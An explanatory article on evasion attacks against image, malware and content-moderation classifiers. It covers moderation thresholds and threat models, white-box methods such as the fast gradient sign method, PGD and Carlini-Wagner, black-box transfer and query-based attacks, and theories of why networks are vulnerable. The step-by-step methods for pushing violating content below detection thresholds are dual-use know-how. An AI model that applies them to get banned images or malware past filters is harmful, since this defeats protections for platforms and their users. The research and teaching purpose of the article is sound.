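# Evasion attacks on deployed classifiers, and the 2019 cases at Facebook

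## What a deployed classifier does and what an evasion attack changes

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category, such as spam or ordinary mail, malware or harmless file, banned photo or permitted one. An evasion attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes a deployed classifier misclassify it but preserves the meaning or function the sender wants. Spammers, malware writers and people who post banned images have reasons to look for such changes, and in 2019 Facebook had to deal with uploads altered to get past its moderation systems.

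An input that someone has altered on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong is usually called an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute such inputs for neural networks and simpler models, and research then grew quickly.

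### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier usually computes a score before it gives an answer. Software first converts the photo, message or file into a list of numbers, called features. A function that developers have fitted to labelled examples then uses those features to compute a score for each category. If there are many categories, the classifier picks the one with the highest score. If there are only two, such as violating and permitted, one score is enough, and the operator sets a threshold above which the system acts on the input.

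Such a system produces a false negative when a violating item scores below the threshold and stays up, and a false positive when a harmless item scores above it and comes down. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more violating items stay up. In December 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, conceded that its error rates were too high and that it too often removed harmless content, according to The National News Desk's *Meta says it’s moderating too harshly with more scrutiny coming* (2024). Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* opens with Mark Zuckerberg's announcement on 7 January 2025 that the company would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content". Although Zuckerberg was not talking about evasion, a higher threshold should also make it easier, because an attacker has to lower a post's score less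 to get it from 0.97 to below 0.95 than to below 0.80.

### One upload through a moderation system

Platforms rarely rely on a single threshold. The Oversight Board (2024), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes automated classifiers that sort content into what stays up, what comes down and what goes to human review. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, a survey by Facebook researchers Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), describes the process more fully. The researchers draw on their experience at Facebook, but they caution in a footnote that they are not describing how Facebook itself tackles violations, so the scheme below is a typical one.

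When someone posts a photo that breaks the rules, classifiers inspect it. If they rate it as violating with very high confidence, the system may remove it immediately and automatically. If the score is lower but still suspicious, the photo goes to a queue for human review, and the network may meanwhile rank it lower in feeds so that fewer people see it. Trained, paid reviewers remove the photo if several of them agree that it breaks the rules. Factual claims go to outside fact-checkers instead. A photo that no classifier flags can still reach the reviewers through a user's report. The system may also reconsider a post that has drawn a lot of attention. For example, 15 disbelieving or fact-checking comments at 1,000 impressions would make it more likely that the post is a hoax. Users can appeal against the decision.

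In effect, the scheme has a high threshold for removal and a lower one for review. Halevy and colleagues want the automated part to favour recall, the share of violating posts it catches, because reviewers can later pick out the harmless posts it flags.

Whether an evasion succeeds depends on how far it lowers the classifier's score and on what the sender wants. Suppose a platform automatically removes photos that score 0.98 or above and sends those that score from 0.70 up to 0.98 to human reviewers. An alteration that lowers a photo's score from 0.99 to 0.85 prevents automatic removal but sends the photo to a reviewer, who will probably recognise what it shows. Lowering the score to 0.60 avoids review too, but only until a user reports the photo. That is enough for someone who wants a video to spread for an afternoon, but it may not be for someone who wants to keep a shop for illegal goods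 open for a year.

How the platform counts violations also matters. One measure that Halevy and colleagues list is the proactive rate, the percentage of violating content that the algorithms found before users reported it. If a platform can count only the violations that somebody eventually found, this rate leaves out altered posts that no classifier flags and no user reports. Prevalence, which platforms typically estimate from a sample, can include such posts. Its more useful form measures how often people see violating posts. Prevalence can still be hard to interpret, because effective enforcement on one day may prompt determined offenders to change their methods, and the figure can then rise over the following days.

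### The formal definition

Write x for the original input, y for its correct label and C(x) for the classifier's decision, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) does. An evasion attack succeeds if the sender finds a perturbation d, the difference between the original and the altered input, such that

C(x + d) ≠ y, with d in Ω.

Ω is the set of allowed changes d, those after which x + d still serves the sender's purpose. A moderation filter with score s and threshold θ catches a post x when s(x) ≥ θ. For a rule-violating post that the filter would catch, the condition becomes s(x + d) < θ.

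Without Ω the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could simply replace a banned photo with a picture of a teapot. The correct label also has to stay the same, because if an edit turns a forbidden post into a permitted one, a classifier that lets it through is correct and has not been evaded. This condition can be hard to check under content rules, because the correct label can depend on context. In an example from the Facebook survey, a picture of a bloody body is probably not allowed, but it may be if the scene is a birth.

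With more than two categories, researchers separate untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label will do, from targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write the targeted version as a minimisation. Let hᵢ(x) be the score for category i and t the category the attacker wants. The quantity to push down is

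f(x) = (the highest hᵢ(x) among all categories other than t) − hₜ(x).

Suppose a classifier gives a photo 0.7 for nudity, 0.2 for violence and 0.1 for harmless, and the sender wants "harmless". Then f is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and the attack works once an allowed change brings f below zero. An attacker can also require a margin and stop only when f is below some −κ, which seems prudent for anyone unsure of the exact model. For a filter with two categories, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. The direction of the error still matters, and defenders often care about only one. A malicious program that passes as harmless is a security problem, but they may not care about a harmless program that is flagged.

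The definition concerns the worst input that a sender can find, and ordinary testing is bad at finding such inputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Company figures should therefore be read with care. For example, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that in early testing, AI systems caught more than twice as much violating adult sexual solicitation as people did, with a rate of mistakes over 60% lower. That may well be a large improvement on average, but an average does not measure how the same systems perform against someone who keeps altering a post until it passes.

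Researchers therefore measure robustness in other ways. One measure is the share of test inputs for which some d in the allowed set causes an error. Another is the size of the smallest d that causes an error, averaged over inputs. These values are usually too hard to compute exactly, so researchers run the best attack they have and report its results. If that attack is weak, the model will look more robust than it is.

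### Which changes count as allowed

Much of the research on images defines Ω by distance, allowing any d whose size stays within a limit ε. This size can be measured in several ways.

- L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of ε means that no pixel may move by more than ε.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.
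- L0 is the number of values that change at all, however much each one changes.

L-infinity and L2 distance can rank the same two changes in opposite order. In a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness levels from 0 to 255, shifting every pixel by 4 levels gives an L-infinity distance of 4 and an L2 distance of 400. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 255 on both measures. An L-infinity limit of 8 therefore permits the faint shift and forbids the white dot, while an L2 limit of 300 does the reverse.

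These measures also match human perception poorly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change to a person but, for most images, is a large one by any of these measures. Images at the same L2 distance from an original can range from nearly identical to obviously damaged.

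Their larger complaint is that real attackers seldom need to hide the change. They grouped attackers by what each is free to do, then looked for a plausible example of each group.

| What the attacker may submit | Cases in Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | No compelling one found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match; a compromising photo of a particular person |
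| Anything that a human would take for a genuine input | A disguise that must pass a face-recognition camera while guards patrol |
| Anything that carries a certain content or payload | Spam; malware; any objectionable image that a troll wants on a platform |
| Anything at all | A stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition |

In moderation, it matters little whether viewers can see that an image or video has been altered. The boxing match's audience is on the sender's side and will put up with odd cropping or a large border as long as it can follow the fight. Viewers of the compromising photo are neutral, but the picture only has to show clearly who the person is. Some attackers have no original to perturb. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a company whose face-recognition service several US state agencies used to verify claimants, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks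 in the second half of 2020, including masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Such attacks can be written as x + d only in a very loose sense.

Carlini and colleagues accept that the distance-based version is highly limited, but argue that it is precise enough for people to test claims against, and that a model that fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against a freer attacker too. (Ian Goodfellow is an author of both papers, so the two camps are not far apart.) This defence seems right for images on a social network, since an attacker who may make large changes can also make tiny ones. But passing the test proves little about how a model handles crops, borders and overlays.

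The inference is less reliable for programs. The attacker edits a file, but the classifier works on features that software extracts from the file. Even an attacker who knows which features to change may find that no working program has the features needed. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Because of it, an attack that looks easy as a small shift in a list of numbers can be impossible to carry out. They propose defining the allowed set on the real object rather than on its features, using four constraints.

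The attacker must first define which transformations are available, for example that code may be added to a program but not removed. The altered object must also keep its semantics. No general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so the paper uses a suite of tests and treats the original and altered programs as equivalent if they behave alike on every test. The object must also look plausible to a human who inspects it, and judging this often takes a person. Finally, the change must survive any processing before or around the classifier, such as image compression or the removal of dead code. An earlier attack on Android malware detectors did not meet this last requirement. It added entries to the file in which an app lists its permissions and components. The malware still worked, but a defender could undo the attack by removing the permissions that the app never used.

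The same four constraints apply fairly directly to a post on a social network. The sender can edit the picture or the words. The message has to survive, and readers have to be able to understand it. The platform may resize or compress the file before any classifier runs.

### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack leaves the model unchanged, whereas poisoning corrupts it, usually through the examples it learns from. The NIST taxonomy places poisoning at training time and evasion at deployment time, when the model has finished learning and is handling new inputs. Vassilev and colleagues class both as integrity violations, attacks that force a system to perform against its purpose. The taxonomy separates these from availability attacks, which stop other people from using the system, and privacy attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data. Backdoor poisoning requires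 control at both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the error.

On a live platform, an evasion attack can also affect later versions of the model, because the platform trains them on labels that reviewers assign. If a reviewer wrongly clears an altered post, that post can become a mislabelled training example. A sender who only wanted the post to stay up has still carried out an evasion attack, even if the post affects later training.

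### What the attacker knows, can change and gets back

A classifier is robust or fragile only relative to an attacker with particular means, which a threat model describes. Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and NIST uses nearly the same headings. The attacker's goal against a moderation system or a security filter is to get a violating input past it, which leaves three questions: what does the attacker know about the model, what can they change, and what feedback do they get? NIST lists feedback under capabilities, as "query access", but it varies so much on real services that it deserves a separate question.

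Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the model's architecture and parameters, and can use gradient methods to calculate a perturbation. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works but may be able to send it inputs and see the results. NIST uses "gray-box" for everything in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a no-box level, where the attacker has neither knowledge of the model nor direct access to it.

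Researchers mostly test defences in the white-box setting, where the attacker knows how the system works, even though few real attackers do. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defence that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against an uninformed one, but the reverse is not true. Platforms see it differently, and Halevy and colleagues write that some methods have to stay confidential because bad actors would otherwise use them in attacks. I doubt the two positions conflict as much as they seem to.

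Secrecy is of some use to a platform because it makes attacks harder while it lasts. But one leak can end it, so it shouldn't count as part of the model's measured robustness.

What an attacker can change depends mostly on the allowed set, but also on the attacker's starting point, computing power and patience. A troll who will settle for any objectionable image can try another if the filter catches the first, while someone who wants to harass a particular person has to get that person's picture past the filter.

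**Feedback.** Some services that sell classification return a confidence score for every query, so a customer can see how changes to the input affect the score. Others return only the label. A social network provides less feedback, and provides it more slowly. In the scheme of Halevy and colleagues, the system removes violating content and notifies its author, which amounts to returning a label. A demoted post stays up, and its author may notice only a smaller audience. When a post disappears after two days, its author cannot easily tell whether a classifier caught it, a user reported it, or the platform found it through media matching, which compares uploads with stored fingerprints of known banned items.

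The order of moves also matters. If attackers have to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train a new model on them, which Gilmer and colleagues regard as a significant advantage. A defender who has to commit first needs a model that withstands every method anyone may come up with later. In spam filtering, malware detection and content moderation, both sides repeatedly change their methods in response to each other. A content moderation defence that reacts to last week's alterations can therefore be useful even though it would fail a white-box test.

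## How a perturbation is computed when the model is known

A white-box attacker can calculate which changes to an input will lower its score. For every input value there is a slope, the amount by which the score rises per unit of increase when that value goes up slightly and all the others stay put. The list of these slopes is the gradient, written ∇s(x). If the slope for one pixel is 0.03, brightening that pixel by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.003, and darkening it by 0.1 lowers the score by about as much. For a small perturbation d the effects add up:

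s(x + d) ≈ s(x) + ∇s(x) · d.

The dot means multiplying each slope by the change in its input and summing the products. To get under a threshold, the attacker lowers the inputs with positive slopes and raises those with negative slopes.

An attacker who knows a neural network's parameters can compute gradients by backpropagation, the same method developers use in training. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce errors on fixed examples, while the attacker adjusts the example and keeps the parameters fixed. Backpropagation runs the model forwards to get the score, then works back through the layers once to get the slope of the score with respect to every input value. Someone without the parameters could estimate the slopes by changing one pixel at a time, but that would take 10,000 extra queries for a picture of 10,000 pixels.

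### Why many tiny changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, then adds up the results and a constant b: s(x) = w · x + b. Its gradient is w for every input, so the approximation above is exact.

Take a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. That gives 10,000 inputs. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, the filter removes anything that scores 0 or more, and a banned photo scores 0.8. The sender may change each pixel by at most 0.01, or between two and three levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. If they darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative one, each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. With 10,000 such changes the score falls by 1.0, from 0.8 to −0.2, and the photo gets through. (This assumes that no pixel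 is already fully black or white.)

Suppose the sender instead tosses a coin to decide the direction of each pixel's change. Each change affects the score as much as before, but about half raise it and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. Their sum is typically about 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, which leaves the photo's score near 0.79 or 0.81. A random pattern that lowered the score by 0.8 would be 80 standard deviations from the average, so trying more random patterns will not help.

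*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general form for a linear score. If there are n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by εmn. Changing each input by ε in a random direction moves it by about εm√n. Knowing the weights therefore multiplies the effect by about √n, which is 10 for 100 inputs and 100 for 10,000. The L-infinity size of the perturbation is ε in every case, so more inputs help the attacker unless the weights shrink in proportion.

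This is also why random noise is a poor substitute for an attacker's perturbations in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with noise of ±ε added to each pixel. The network misclassified 86.2% of the images they altered using the gradient, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

### Two attacks published in 2013

Earlier research covered evading linear classifiers and a few related ones. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) extended the idea to any classifier whose score has a usable gradient, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. Their attacker sets a maximum distance from the original input and looks for the lowest score within it. They argue that the attacker should not stop just below the threshold, because the defender could catch the input again by adjusting the threshold slightly.

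The attacker computes the gradient at the current point and takes a small step that lowers the score. If the new point is too far from the original, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. The attacker repeats this process until further steps barely lower the score.

Following the score alone can lead to strange places. A classifier has seen no training data in most of the input space, and its score there may be flat or unreliable. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term, which they call mimicry, that pulls the altered input towards known legitimate examples. The attacker then minimises

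F(x) = s(x) − λ · (density of legitimate examples near x),

where λ sets how strong the pull is.

They first tried this on a support vector machine, a type of classifier that separates two categories with as wide a margin as it can. It had learned from 100 training images to tell the digit 3 from the digit 7. Without mimicry, the attack turned a 3 into an image that the classifier labeled a 7 but that hardly looked like one. Adding mimicry made the result look like a blend of the two digits.

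The second test was closer to practice. Its target was a detector for malicious PDF files that counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords appeared in a file. Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt the file but adding one is easy, so the researchers allowed the counts only to rise. It was also fairly easy to turn an altered list of counts back into a real file, so the inverse feature-mapping problem hardly arose. They set each version of the detector to flag 0.5% of harmless files and measured how many malicious ones it missed. The linear version missed almost all of the malicious files once 5 to 10 keywords had been added to each.

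Neural networks at first seemed much more robust because the first attack searched them poorly. In large regions their score was so flat that the gradient was close to zero, and the search stopped after a few steps. Adding the mimicry term gave the search a direction to follow, and many more files got past the classifier.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, worked on image classifiers, from small networks for handwritten digits to the larger AlexNet and QuocNet. They started from a chosen wrong label t and asked for the closest image x′ that would receive it:

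minimise ‖x′ − x‖² subject to C(x′) = t, with every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1.

This is hard to solve directly because a label gives no hint of progress until it flips. They replaced the condition with a loss, a number that falls as the model assigns more probability to t:

minimise c · ‖x′ − x‖² + loss(x′, t).

The constant c sets how heavily the method penalises moving away from the original. A standard optimisation method called L-BFGS solves the problem for one value of c, and a search over c then finds the closest image that still gets the wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues' summary of the results says that the method reliably found adversarial examples, and that on some datasets, such as the large photo collection ImageNet, people could not distinguish them from the originals. Other networks often misclassified the same images. Shallow linear models were also vulnerable, which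 later mattered in the dispute about what causes adversarial examples.

The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent limit how far the altered input can be from the original, then lower the classifier's score for the correct label as much as possible within that limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead starts with the label the attacker wants and looks for the smallest change that produces it.

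### One step or many

L-BFGS was slow. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, needs a single gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

Here L(x, y) is the loss for the correct label y, which rises as the model gives that label less probability. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel of the original image, keeps only the signs, multiplies them by ε and adds the result to the image. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε, the most the L-infinity limit allows. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead uses the loss for the target label and subtracts the result.

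For a linear classifier with two categories, this is the best possible attack at a given ε. One such model, which distinguished 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on images altered with ε = 0.25. For deeper networks the step is only an approximation, but at the same ε a neural network still misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is plainly visible, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos in ten categories, another network misclassified 87.15% of altered images at ε = 0.1. The paper also shows an example for GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet classifier, with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

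The weakness is that the gradient describes the slope only at the starting point. If the slope changes along the way, a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack of this kind by studying how reliable it is. Its rule is

xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))),

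where α is the length of a step and P moves a point that has left the allowed set back to the nearest point inside it. The steps are as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point within the allowed distance of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit, and keep all pixels within the valid brightness range.
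5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising or a set number of steps is over.

Suppose a pixel starts at 100, with ε = 8, α = 2 and no random start. It may go to 102, 104 and 106, then back to 104 because changes to other pixels have reversed its slope. The fast gradient sign method would have moved it straight to 108.

This kind of search can get stuck at a point where no small step helps, even though a more effective perturbation exists elsewhere. To see how serious this problem was, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five digit images and five CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended in many different places, often as far apart as random points, but the final loss values for each image were tightly clustered, without outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that a model that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients.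 The experiment supports this but does not prove it, because an isolated and much more effective perturbation could still exist where gradient searches rarely go.

Using more steps changes the measured robustness. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack, with perturbations limited to 8 brightness levels, accuracy was 87.3% on ordinary images and 56.1% under the single-step fast gradient sign method. PGD reduced it to 50.0% with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20. Testing with the single-step attack alone would have overstated the network's robustness by about ten percentage points.

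### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the question of the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label. For L2 distance they solve

minimise ‖d‖² + c · f(x + d), with every pixel of x + d between 0 and 1.

Here f is the gap for targeted attacks defined earlier, with its margin κ, but computed from the network's raw scores Z:

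f(x′) = max(highest Zᵢ(x′) among categories other than t − Zₜ(x′), −κ).

The attack works much better with raw scores than with probabilities. A network normally converts raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which flattens out when the model is confident. With two categories, raw scores of 12 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.999994 and 0.000006. If an attacker lowers the 12 to 10, a sixth of the way to the other score, the first probability falls by only about 0.00004, so a search that follows probabilities gets little indication of progress. Carlini and Wagner tried both versions of the gap on 1,000 digit cases. With a random target label, the probability version succeeded in 44% of cases and the raw-score version in all of them. With the hardest label as the target, the probability version succeeded in 18% and the raw-score version again in all of them.

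Pixels also have to stay valid. If the search simply cuts off values above 1 or below 0, it can get stuck at the edge, so the attack searches over a new variable w and sets

xᵢ + dᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel stays between 0 and 1 for any w. If the constant c is too small, the search hardly leaves the original image, but if c is too large, the search changes the label quickly and does little to keep the distance small. The attack therefore looks for the smallest c that still produces a wrong label, and it can start from several random points near the original. It then rounds the pixels to values that an image file can store and checks that the label is still wrong.

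They also built versions for L0 and L-infinity, and compared the L-infinity version with the gradient sign methods on Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier. The "iterative" method below is similar to PGD but does not use random starting points. The table gives the share of images for which each attack succeeded and, in brackets, the average L-infinity change among the successes, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1.

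| Attack | Any wrong label | Randomly chosen label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 100% (0.004) | 2% (0.064) | 0% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 100% (0.004) | 99% (0.01) | 98% (0.03) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.006) | 100% (0.01) |

If any misclassification counts as success, the method that takes the least computation is as good as the others here. The differences in the other columns may matter less for a moderation filter with two categories than for a classifier with 1,000. For L2 and L-infinity, the more thorough attack usually took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ones, but no run took more than a few minutes per image.

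Carlini and Wagner's more careful attack found adversarial examples for every image they tried on networks trained with defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network that had reportedly reduced attack success from 95% to 0.5%. The retraining had inflated the raw scores so much that the computer rounded most gradients of the probabilities to zero. This stopped several older attacks but, as with the flat regions in the PDF detectors, did not remove the adversarial examples.

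### Why trained networks are so sensitive

Researchers still disagree about why such small perturbations are enough to fool a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as pockets in the input space that ordinary data almost never hits, even though they lie close to every ordinary image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. According to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), later work undermined this view by showing that adversarial examples form dense regions rather than isolated points.

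Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed nearly the opposite. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, although many people blamed extreme non-linearity. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easy to train. If so, the arithmetic of the 10,000-pixel image applies to deep networks too.

Several results support the idea that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. A single step in a straight line is enough to fool most networks, and the wrong answer persists over a wide range of ε. Linear models have the same weakness. A group of twelve networks still misclassified 91.1% of digits altered to fool the whole group, even though averaging over many models should reduce the effect of any one model's quirks. A radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points and is far from linear,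 also made many errors (55.4%), but its average confidence in them was just 1.2%. Carlini and Wagner later measured the linearity more directly. As they moved in a straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, the target class's raw score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 over 1,000 test images for each of two datasets.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their output is made of flat pieces joined at creases, and the paper's method finds every crease along a given line. If the explanation were strictly right, an image and its fast-gradient-sign version should lie on the same piece. They did not, and the attack direction crossed more creases than a random one. The paper concludes that the explanation's basic assumption is false.

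A network's score can change slope at many points along a path and still rise or fall at roughly the same rate overall, and the single-step attack needs only that overall slope. The linear approximation gets worse for larger perturbations. Mądry and colleagues found that successful perturbations matched the original gradient less closely as the allowed distance grew, and some even pointed against it.

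Linearity explains how thousands of small effects add up, but not why training attaches weight to so many faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that training does this because the patterns are useful. A network learns whatever helps it predict the label, including faint regularities that people do not use and that a small perturbation can erase or reverse. Researchers call these non-robust features. On this account, the features do predict the label in the data, so relying on them is not an error. An attack works by changing them.

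The best-known evidence that perturbations are more than meaningless noise comes from an experiment with deliberately wrong labels. Researchers perturbed photos until a network misclassified them, then used the wrong answers as labels, so a cat that the network classified as "dog" was labeled "dog". To a person, the resulting training set is full of errors, but Gorton and Lewis (2025) recount in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that a model trained on such data classified ordinary, unaltered images correctly. The perturbations must have carried information that helps predict the label.

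Gorton and Lewis accept that result but explain it differently. Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Each feature is a direction in the network's internal space, and there are too many directions for all of them to be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. On ordinary inputs, few features are active at a time and the interference stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many interfering features so that their effects on one target feature add up, as the effects of small pixel changes did in the linear example. The perturbations would still carry useful information, because the interfering features are useful.

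The researchers tested the idea with a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then approximately reconstructs them. The model packs in more features when each is rarely active, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often features were active in the data. Across 30 models, vulnerability to attack generally rose with superposition, except for a dip where features were arranged in opposite pairs. The researchers also tested whether making a model less vulnerable would reduce superposition. They used adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, and found that it did. The ordinary models had about twice as much interference between features as the adversarially trained ones.

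The evidence from a real network is weaker. Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18, an image classifier in which nobody can set the amount of superposition or measure it directly. Instead, they trained a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the network's internal activity using a few features at a time. The autoencoder was more accurate for robust versions of ResNet18, which is consistent with less superposition but is only indirect evidence. Gorton and Lewis claim only that superposition is at least one cause, though they take seriously the possibility that it is the main one.

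A follow-up study, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), connects the two accounts. It proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, so it has fewer features to represent and less need to pack them together. In a synthetic dataset where the researchers had chosen which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

If that is right, the fall in superposition after adversarial training doesn't favor either explanation, because both predict it. The toy experiment that varied superposition directly is better evidence, although changing how often features are active also changes the models' test data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the models with more superposition look safer, hiding part of the effect. Nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment on a real image classifier, which would require a way to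 change superposition without changing the features.

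## How attacks work when the model is hidden

Gradient attacks need the model's parameters, which most platforms and security companies keep secret. An outsider can use three other kinds of attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model and submits the result to the target. In a score-based attack, the attacker estimates the gradient from the scores the target returns. A decision-based attack needs only the target's final label.

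### Attacking a substitute

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, so an attacker with suitable training data needs no feedback from the target to craft an attack. They can train their own model, called a substitute, attack it with any white-box method, and send the altered input to the target.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that an attacker doesn't need a large dataset if the target labels the training examples. They started with 150 images of handwritten digits, had the target label them, and trained a substitute model on the results. They then altered each image slightly in a direction that changed the substitute's output, had the target label the new images, and trained the substitute again. Each round doubled the number of images, so a second run that began with 100 hand-drawn digits reached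 6,400 labelled images after six rounds. Random noise did not work as a source of new images because the substitute failed to learn from it.

The two substitutes classified 81.20% and 67.00% of ordinary digit images correctly, compared with 94.97% for the target. But the target misclassified 84.24% of the images altered to fool the first substitute and 78.72% of those altered to fool the second. The changes were large, up to 0.3 of the brightness range per pixel, though people could still read the digits. In tests on German traffic signs, the target misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03% of the altered images, and those made with the least accurate of three substitutes worked at least as well as those made with the others.

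A substitute can work even if it is poor at the task, as long as its decision boundary, the line where its answer changes, runs roughly where the target's does. It can also be a different kind of model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression, a simple linear method, both worked as substitutes for every type of classifier in the study except decision trees.

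Transfer is less dependable when the attacker wants a particular wrong label or when developers prepare for it. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) cites a defence that trains the model on adversarial examples from several substitutes. This defence had stopped nearly all the attacks in a public competition that year. An attacker who sends no queries also learns nothing about why an attempt failed.

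### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns a score, an attacker can measure a slope without seeing the parameters. They raise one input value by a small amount h, lower it by the same amount, and compare the two scores:

slope for value i ≈ (score with value i raised by h − score with value i lowered by h) / 2h.

If the scores are 0.9003 and 0.8997 with h = 0.01, the slope is 0.0006 / 0.02 = 0.03. Once the attacker has estimated all the slopes, they can use them in a white-box method such as projected gradient descent.

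Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculate in *ZOO* how many queries it takes to estimate a gradient for Inception v3, which takes colour pictures of 299 by 299 pixels. Each picture has 268,203 values, so at two queries per value a single gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Their own attack avoids this by estimating the gradient for only a few values at a time, starting with the pixels that seem to matter most, and changing only those values before estimating more. On the datasets they tested, it was about as effective as the Carlini-Wagner attack.

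Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cut the cost much further by changing all the pixels at once. They add a random pattern u to the image, then subtract the same pattern, and record both scores. If adding the pattern gives the higher score, the gradient points partly along u. With n such patterns, each scaled by a small number σ, the estimate is

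g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ uᵢ · [s(x + σuᵢ) − s(x − σuᵢ)].

The estimate is rough, but projected gradient descent uses only the sign of each slope. The researchers tested the attack on Inception v3. It aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label and could change each pixel value by at most 0.05. They then reduced the feedback available to the attack in stages.

| What the target returns | Success rate | Median queries |
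|---|---|---|
| Scores for all categories | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

If the classifier returns only the score for its top label, the attacker has to start with a picture that already gets the wanted label and gradually blend in the original. If it returns no score, the attacker has to estimate one. Ilyas and colleagues did this by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the classifier still gave the wanted label, which takes many queries for each estimate.

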